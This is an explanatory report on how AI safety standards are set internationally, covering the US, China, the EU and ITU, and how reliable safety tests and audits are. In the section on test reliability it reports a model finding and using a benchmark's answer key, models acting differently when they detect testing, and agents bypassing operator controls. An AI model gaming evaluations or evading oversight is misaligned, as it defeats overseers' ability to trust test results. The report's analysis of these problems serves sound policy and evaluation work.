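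In May, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which more than 280 organisations had joined in 2023. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the group now focuses on measurement, adoption and innovation. Security, however, gained emphasis when an executive order of 2 June directed agencies to quickly develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, as summarised in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

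Another order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its standards task barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives the aim as "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

The centre has few resources for this aim. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

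Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect the White House connection to raise its profile and perhaps its funding. Foreign standards experts may be more cautious about relying on its tests if they cannot see the results or think the White House has influenced those results.

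The centre is still producing guidance. In October it worked with two US security agencies on ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### China's state-led system

The Standardization Administration of China, part of the government's market regulator, represents the country at ISO and IEC. Ministries lead standards work in their own sectors, and companies do much of the drafting (Kerry, 2024, *Small yards, big tents*). China's 2021 standards strategy encourages companies to take part in international bodies. It also promotes partnerships through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment, and the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

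Under the strategy, China also aims to bring 85% of its domestic standards into line with international ones. The United States Studies Centre points out that this target is ambiguous. If 70 of China's 100 standards in some field match international ones, China could reach 85 by adopting 15 international standards or by persuading ISO to adopt 15 Chinese ones. The first route would increase foreign influence over China's standards, while the second would increase China's influence abroad.

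Within China, the cybersecurity committee TC260 writes the technical detail for regulators' rules. It published a guide on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, about 19 months before the cyberspace regulator issued binding measures on the subject. Its September 2025 guide to generative AI emergencies sorts incidents into four levels. For the three more serious levels, a company should report immediately if five incidents occur in 24 hours, more than 10,000 users are affected, or the incident could harm society, according to Mondaq's legal overview *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

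Chinese standards also increasingly address loss of control. In May 2026, three government agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Unlike NIST's voluntary framework, this standard would be binding on companies.

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the technology from development to operation. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more closely and disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. The government also plans transition periods and sector-by-sector trials of the rules to make compliance easier, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ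 tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*.

Standards that cover an AI system's whole life cycle could address risks that arise after pre-launch tests. For example, if an office agent passed a test in January and was due to gain access to the company's payment system in June, such a standard could require a new test first. The Chinese government has yet to write the texts that will determine whether its standards do this.

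Abroad, China favours established international bodies. Its July 2025 global AI governance plan supports work through ITU, ISO and IEC and dialogue among national standards bodies, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) reports that a year later, in a position paper for a United Nations meeting, China called for a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risk levels of large AI models. Such a standard could affect which models, including American ones, other countries treat as dangerous.

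ITU suits a government-led strategy because states are its voting members. It has published more than 150 AI-related standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race But China Wants to*. But Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for*, notes that critics say ITU's weak procedures have let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including major US companies, have dropped out. An ITU standard may have little effect on the main AI developers if they had no part in writing it.

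*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 179 member states agreed at ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha that ITU should support the development of international AI standards. The agreement is mainly about making communications technology more efficient and resilient, so it does not put ITU in charge of AI safety. The United States and China both won seats on ITU's governing council for 2027 to 2030, according to *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (Business News This Week, 2026).

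### The EU tries to export its legal requirements

The EU's influence begins with its market. A South Korean company that sells recruitment software in Europe has to meet the AI Act. To avoid running two quality systems, it may use the European one everywhere and ask its national standards body to support similar rules at ISO. Scholars call this spread of EU rules through trade the "Brussels effect".

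Europe can also influence international standards through the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC. Under each agreement, one body can lead the drafting of a standard while members of both vote on the same text. This saves work, but it also brings international ideas into European standards. When ISO leads, experts from the United States and China help write a text that may become a European standard. The Commission's power to refuse citation is then the EU's main protection against a text that does not fit its law.

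Each EU member country has its own vote at ISO and IEC, while the United States and China have one each. If enough European countries agreed, they could block a draft in SC 42, but they would need votes from many other countries to pass one. Each national body decides its own position, so European countries don't have to vote together.

According to Kerry, the Commission sought a larger role in international bodies in its 2022 standardisation strategy. For AI, the EU has so far had more success keeping out an unsuitable standard, ISO/IEC 42001, than exporting its own. European experts could propose parts of EN 18286 to SC 42, but countries without an equivalent of the AI Act would have less reason to want a standard built around the Act.

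The EU and the United States have also tried to coordinate. Their Trade and Technology Council agreed on some AI terminology, compared methods of assessing risk, and set up a mechanism for sharing information about standards. According to the United States Studies Centre, some have described the mechanism as little more than an agreement to exchange emails.

### What proposals and posts say about influence

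China's market regulator announced on 24 November 2026 that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total clearly shows that China is active in setting standards, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a measure of control.

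The total doesn't separate published standards from those still being drafted. It also counts a standard on maintaining factory machines the same as one that defines risk for every AI system. Broader counts are even harder to interpret. China led 214 ISO and IEC standards in the first eight months of 2026 and made 288 new proposals, according to 24 часа's *КМГ*, which relays Chinese state media. In the same period, China took on leadership of 14 technical committees, including one on artificial ice and snow landscapes.

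Payments can also inflate participation numbers. The United States Studies Centre notes that China has offered companies subsidies or tax credits based on how many proposals they submit or experts they send. If a company receives 100,000 yuan per proposal, it can triple its subsidy by splitting one standard into three, without adding any new rules.

Other countries can also shape the content of a project that one country leads. The Chinese regulator highlighted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which China developed with several other countries. NIST lists itself as a contributor to an SC 42 project on the same subject, which is probably the same project. NIST also contributes to SC 42's work on red teaming and conformity assessment, and edits a standard format for reporting AI incidents.

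Several countries also hold leadership posts in SC 42, and smaller countries can lead important projects. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, which builds on testing tools its government developed. More than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies attended the April 2026 SC 42 meeting in Singapore that considered the proposal, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

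Adoption abroad is better evidence of influence than the number of proposals. A Chinese standards official said that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data-quality standard whose development China led, as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance (付, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, 2026). If European experts do use the standard, that is real influence, though much weaker than legal effect, which would require the Commission to cite a European standard based on it. By mid-October, the Commission had cited only EN 18286.

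Failed proposals, such as China's WAPI and the American companies' push for ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe, show that state power and market power both have limits. Other failures may never become public. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish more about votes, proposals and contributions. If they also published drafts, researchers could check whose clauses reached the final text and learn more than they would by counting projects.

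### A contest between states or between firms?

*Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, a master's thesis by Tripathi (2025), argues that states are competing for control of AI standards to spread their values and gain economic and military advantages. China, for example, sends large delegations to standards bodies and lobbies developing countries for votes at the ITU, sometimes alongside technology deals. The thesis warns of a possible split into two blocs, one with strong requirements on fairness and human oversight and the other with more emphasis on security and state authority.

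The governments' own language supports part of this argument, since a US agency would be unlikely to have "dominance" as a goal if it saw standards as purely an engineering matter. But stated aims are weak evidence of results. Tripathi relied on public documents and other people's analyses, and did not interview the people who negotiate the standards.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings and CSET have argued that fears of a Chinese takeover of standards bodies are overstated. They say these fears don't reflect how the bodies work or what participants experience, and that a government-led overhaul could damage the system it was meant to protect. The United States Studies Centre saw no sign of capture at ISO or IEC but thinks the risk could grow.

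National votes also don't always reflect national interests. For example, Microsoft employees head some European delegations to JTC 21. Firms and the state are harder to separate in China, where the government subsidises participation in standards-setting and has close ties to industry. But even a Chinese company may propose a standard mainly because it already sells a product that meets it.

The evidence better supports the view that firms do most of the drafting of international standards. Governments have more control over what happens to a finished standard. They can make it compulsory, as China plans to do for agents, or refuse to accept it, as the Commission did with 42001. A government with little influence over a text in SC 42 can therefore still decide whether companies at home have to follow it.

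### A role for national safety institutes

Some researchers want government AI safety institutes to help write shared standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first such institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical bodies that tested advanced AI but had no power to regulate it. Their testing experience could help standards committees that lack experts on the most capable models. Critics worry that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and are too close to the industry whose models they test.

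Fort compares three groups of countries that could cooperate through their institutes. "Responsiveness" means how quickly a group could write and revise standards, and "legitimacy" means how widely others would accept them.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and like-minded governments | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most capable models |
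| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All SC 42 members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The ratings are Fort's judgements rather than measurements, but the trade-off is plausible. A small group can agree quickly on a limit for dangerous abilities, but countries outside the group have little reason to accept that limit.

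The nearest thing to the like-minded group is an international network that CAISI founded in November 2024. Its ten members include the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States, but not China. The network has published key practices for evaluating AI, and questions its members have not settled, in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The practices are not formal standards, but a member could turn them into a proposal for SC 42, much as Singapore did with its own testing tools.

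Political changes since 2024 have made it harder for national AI institutes to write shared rules. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American centre that tests AI models must now also promote US dominance. Other countries may doubt that the American centre can be a neutral partner.

Incident reporting may be the easiest area for the United States and China to agree on first. NIST is editing SC 42's format for incident reports, and TC260 already has rules on when companies should report. The two governments could agree to record the same facts when an AI agent escapes its controls, such as the time of the escape and how the operator stopped the agent, without first agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release.

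## Do AI safety standards work like telecommunications and semiconductor standards?

Committees write AI safety standards much as they write telecommunications and semiconductor standards, but firms have different reasons to follow them. A phone maker follows a mobile standard because its phones otherwise couldn't connect to mobile networks, whereas an AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still have a working product.

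| | Mobile networks | Computer chips | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm gains by matching others | Its phones work on every network | Its chips fit other firms' products | Usually little, unless a regulator or customer asks |
| Patents and royalties | Essential patents earn some firms large royalties | Important in memory, as the Rambus case showed | No visible role so far |
| Can outsiders measure compliance? | Mostly | Yes, often to a single number | Often for procedures, much less for a model's behaviour |
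| Speed of technical change | A new generation about every ten years | A new memory generation every few years | New models every few months |
| Who enforces the standard | Network operators and customers | Customers, through contracts | Regulators, large customers and insurers |
| What happens to a firm that ignores it | Its phones cannot connect | Few customers can use its chips | Its model still runs, but it may pay a fine or lose a contract |

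### Why someone has to enforce a safety standard

A phone that doesn't follow the network's standard gets no signal, so its owner notices the problem when they switch it on and takes it back to the shop. But when an AI developer skips a safety test, its customers may never notice.

Legal penalties are a weaker threat than losing access to the network. For a developer with revenue of $2 billion a year, the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than five hours' sales. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $60 million, or about 11 days' sales. An order to withdraw the model would hurt much more, but a regulator first has to discover the violation.

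Whether a standard needs enforcement depends more on its type than on the industry. Laptops with weak early Wi-Fi security could still connect, so compatibility did not guarantee good security. In AI, compatibility standards for agents should need little enforcement.

A safety rule inside such a compatibility standard could be partly self-enforcing. If payment companies refused any AI agent that did not carry a record of who authorised the purchase, a developer that ignored the rule would have an agent that could not make purchases. But this works only for things the other company can see. A payment company can check the authorisation record, but not whether the same agent would help plan a cyberattack.

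### Influence without royalties

Patents have played no visible part in the disputes over AI safety standards. A company probably doesn't need any patented invention to follow a standard on procedures, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

A developer that shapes a safety standard gains mainly by avoiding costs, for example when the standard requires a test it already runs. It cannot charge competitors for using the standard's text the way Qualcomm can charge its competitors for using its patented inventions. AI developers therefore have less to gain from sending engineers to standards meetings, but they also face less risk of a dispute like the one over Rambus's patents.

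This could change if a standard required a test that one company owned. That company could charge for access, and if it also developed AI models, it would know the questions in advance.

### From burning toys to "robust" AI

Hadfield and Clark describe a precise flammability test in Canada's toy safety rules. A laboratory holds a sample of a soft toy's outer fabric at a 45-degree angle and touches it with a flame. The toy fails if the fabric ignites within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Two laboratories should nearly always reach the same verdict, just as two engineers should agree on whether a stack of memory chips is taller than 775 microns.

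AI rules have no comparable test for words such as "fair", "robust" or "explainable". Hadfield and Clark call this a "technical deficit". They doubt that standards bodies will fix it, because these bodies have so far mostly written procedures and left companies to choose the tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harm. Makers of other safety-critical systems often have to meet numerical reliability targets.

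Aviation software is complex too, but its US makers can show that they comply with safety rules by following DO-178C, a detailed industry standard for methods and tests. Complexity alone therefore does not explain why AI safety standards work differently from telecommunications and semiconductor standards. Programmers write aviation software to a specification, and testers can check the program against it. A language model is harder to check this way because it learns its behaviour from data, and its developer cannot list everything that customers will ask it to do.

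### How reliable are AI safety tests?

Some safety tests give fairly repeatable results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a tool that scores models' safety from 0 to 100. For the safer models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the score over ten runs. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9 points, partly because those nine were among the ten. Still, a standard could remove much of the effect of chance by requiring ten runs instead of one.

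Repeating a test does not help when people disagree about what counts as safe. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission gave two AI agents tasks involving fraud or private information in nine languages. People and two AI judges marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

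One AI judge disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other disagreed in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. The human judges also disagreed among themselves, and some tasks had no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

Each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, and the main results come from a single run. The better agent passed about 46% on average. If the tasks were a random sample, a score of 46% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the test could not reliably show whether the agent met a pass mark of 50%. The institutes ran the exercise to find problems of this kind, and a more mature test would probably do better.

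Trained professionals can disagree even more. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI systems' responses on mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The paper argues that they disagreed because safety was too poorly defined to measure reliably, and it recommends better definitions rather than giving up on measurement.

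Joint exercises might eventually settle some of these disagreements, as a joint experiment did for measuring oxygen in silicon. Unlike silicon, though, an AI model may change its behaviour when someone measures it.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this and related evidence. Anthropic also found internal signs that a model believed it was being tested. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

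There is good evidence that a model's test results can change when it recognises that it is being tested. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test.

Suppose a law allows a model to deceive its users in at most 10% of cases, and an auditor finds deception in 5% of tests. If the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, the rate in real use could be 25%. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an overall average cannot reveal this gap. If half the cases are tests and half are real use, a model that is always safe in tests and never safe in real use has the same average as one that is safe half the time in both. An auditor would have to measure the two settings separately, using tests that closely resemble real use.

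Good scores can mislead even if the model does not recognise the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them to sound warm. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models. Comparisons between models are also weak. According to research cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), models' reported resistance to attacks often differs because researchers measured it differently.

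It is easier for a test to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to try to break into its own computers. If the experts get in easily, the defences are poor, but if they fail, a more capable attacker might still succeed.

An AI committee has more freedom than a chip committee because tests for AI are poor. No test is established yet, so the committee can defend any of several. But passing the test it chooses also proves less than passing a chip test. This probably helps explain why standards bodies have written so many rules about procedures, which an auditor can check by reading records and interviewing staff.

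### Models change faster than standards

A generation of mobile technology lasts for years partly because operators and phone owners want their equipment to keep working. Its standards stay useful for as long as people use the old phones. AI developers have less reason to wait before changing their systems, and a test written for chatbots may miss the risks of an agent that can spend money.

Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees warned that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it was issued, because developers keep changing their models. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training can also become outdated, because they don't count the extra computing power that developers can now use to improve a model's abilities when it answers a question.

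Rules about procedures last longer. A requirement to test before release makes sense for any model, but it lets the developer choose the test.

### Where the comparison holds

The closest similarities come from how committees work, so they do not depend on whether products have to connect.

Those who write a standard first have an advantage in all three fields, though it is weaker in AI. Replacing ordinary Wi-Fi would have meant changing equipment around the world, whereas companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 could keep many of their procedures under the European text. Agreed definitions also tend to last, and the cost of taking part in drafting leaves much of the work to a few organisations.

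Numerical limits can favour some producers in both AI and chips. Allowing a taller memory stack suited companies that still used solder, and a revenue threshold of $500 million exempts smaller AI developers. But JEDEC's members chose the stack height, while legislators chose the AI threshold. The comparison with chips is therefore more useful for understanding how a limit helps some firms than for understanding who sets it.

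### Is financial auditing a better comparison?

Financial auditing's enforcement system is closer to what AI safety needs. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024). In the United States today, a private body writes the main accounting rules, the law requires listed companies to follow them, and each company pays an outside firm to check its accounts.

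Accounting rules can also change a company's reported profit without changing its business. Suppose a company spends $10 million on new software. If the rules require it to count the whole cost this year, its profit for the year will be $9 million lower than if it can spread the cost evenly over ten years. Similarly, a rule for counting an AI model's dangerous answers could improve its safety score without making the model safer.

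Financial auditing is an especially useful comparison for explaining why an auditor might be lenient, because an auditor can have a conflict of interest that a phone network operator doesn't have when it rejects a phone. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues point out that the firm had reasons to keep its client happy and was also checking work it had helped to design.

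Accounting also shows how people can misunderstand an audit. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", but many people believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud. US inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes and missing wider problems. Customers could similarly mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for proof that a model is safe.

Financial auditors have better evidence than AI safety auditors. If a company reports $5 million in a bank account, the auditor can ask the bank, but no outside organisation can confirm that a model will never help a terrorist. A financial audit also deals mainly with what happened last year, whereas a safety audit has to predict what a model will do.

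Investors and lenders have their own money at stake, so many would want audited accounts even without a law. With AI, much of the harm could fall on people who are neither customers nor investors, so market pressure for strict safety audits is likely to be weaker.

Financial auditing is the better guide to enforcement and auditors' incentives, but it is little help in designing tests that a model may recognise as tests. The semiconductor industry's joint experiments are a better example for that problem, even though silicon is much easier to measure than AI models.

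### Will standards bodies matter for frontier AI?

Standards bodies may have little influence over the most capable models because developers and governments can arrange testing directly, without a standard from ISO or IEC. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so every major US developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

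Under an executive order, the US government asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing such models, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

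Developers also write the safety frameworks that state laws require them to follow, and experts chosen by the Commission wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. An ISO committee that started work on a test today might finish after several more generations of models. Internet standards are a precedent for bypassing ISO, which tried to write them but lost out to newer groups such as the IETF.

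This is a strong case for the next few years, but direct arrangements also have weaknesses. The American agreements are voluntary, and in May the centre had no permanent legal standing. Its tests concentrate on national security. A bank or an insurer cannot require its supplier to pass a government test whose measurements are secret, and a foreign government has little reason to trust the result.

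Governments have not jointly filled this gap either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) identifies three joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes. The United States did not take part in the third, in July 2025, and the paper found no later one.

Roberts and Ziosi offer the best reply to the sceptics. They accept that standards bodies are too slow to write the newest tests, and would leave those to government institutes and industry groups. Standards bodies would concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well. Roberts and Ziosi also think the internet is a poor precedent, because companies needed shared protocols to connect their networks. Safety standards need outside pressure, and the older standards bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers.

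The Illinois audit law may increase demand for such standards, though NIST or a group of auditors could write them instead. The links that Roberts and Ziosi recommend are also incomplete. SC 42 has formal ties to MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, but its relationships with the government institutes appear weak.

ISO and IEC have a procedure for approving specifications written by outside organisations. It is faster than writing a standard from scratch, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that its lighter scrutiny could let companies control the resulting standard for their own benefit. If a leading developer's test became an international standard this way, the developer would have made most of the technical choices, and the committee's main power would be to decide whose test to approve.
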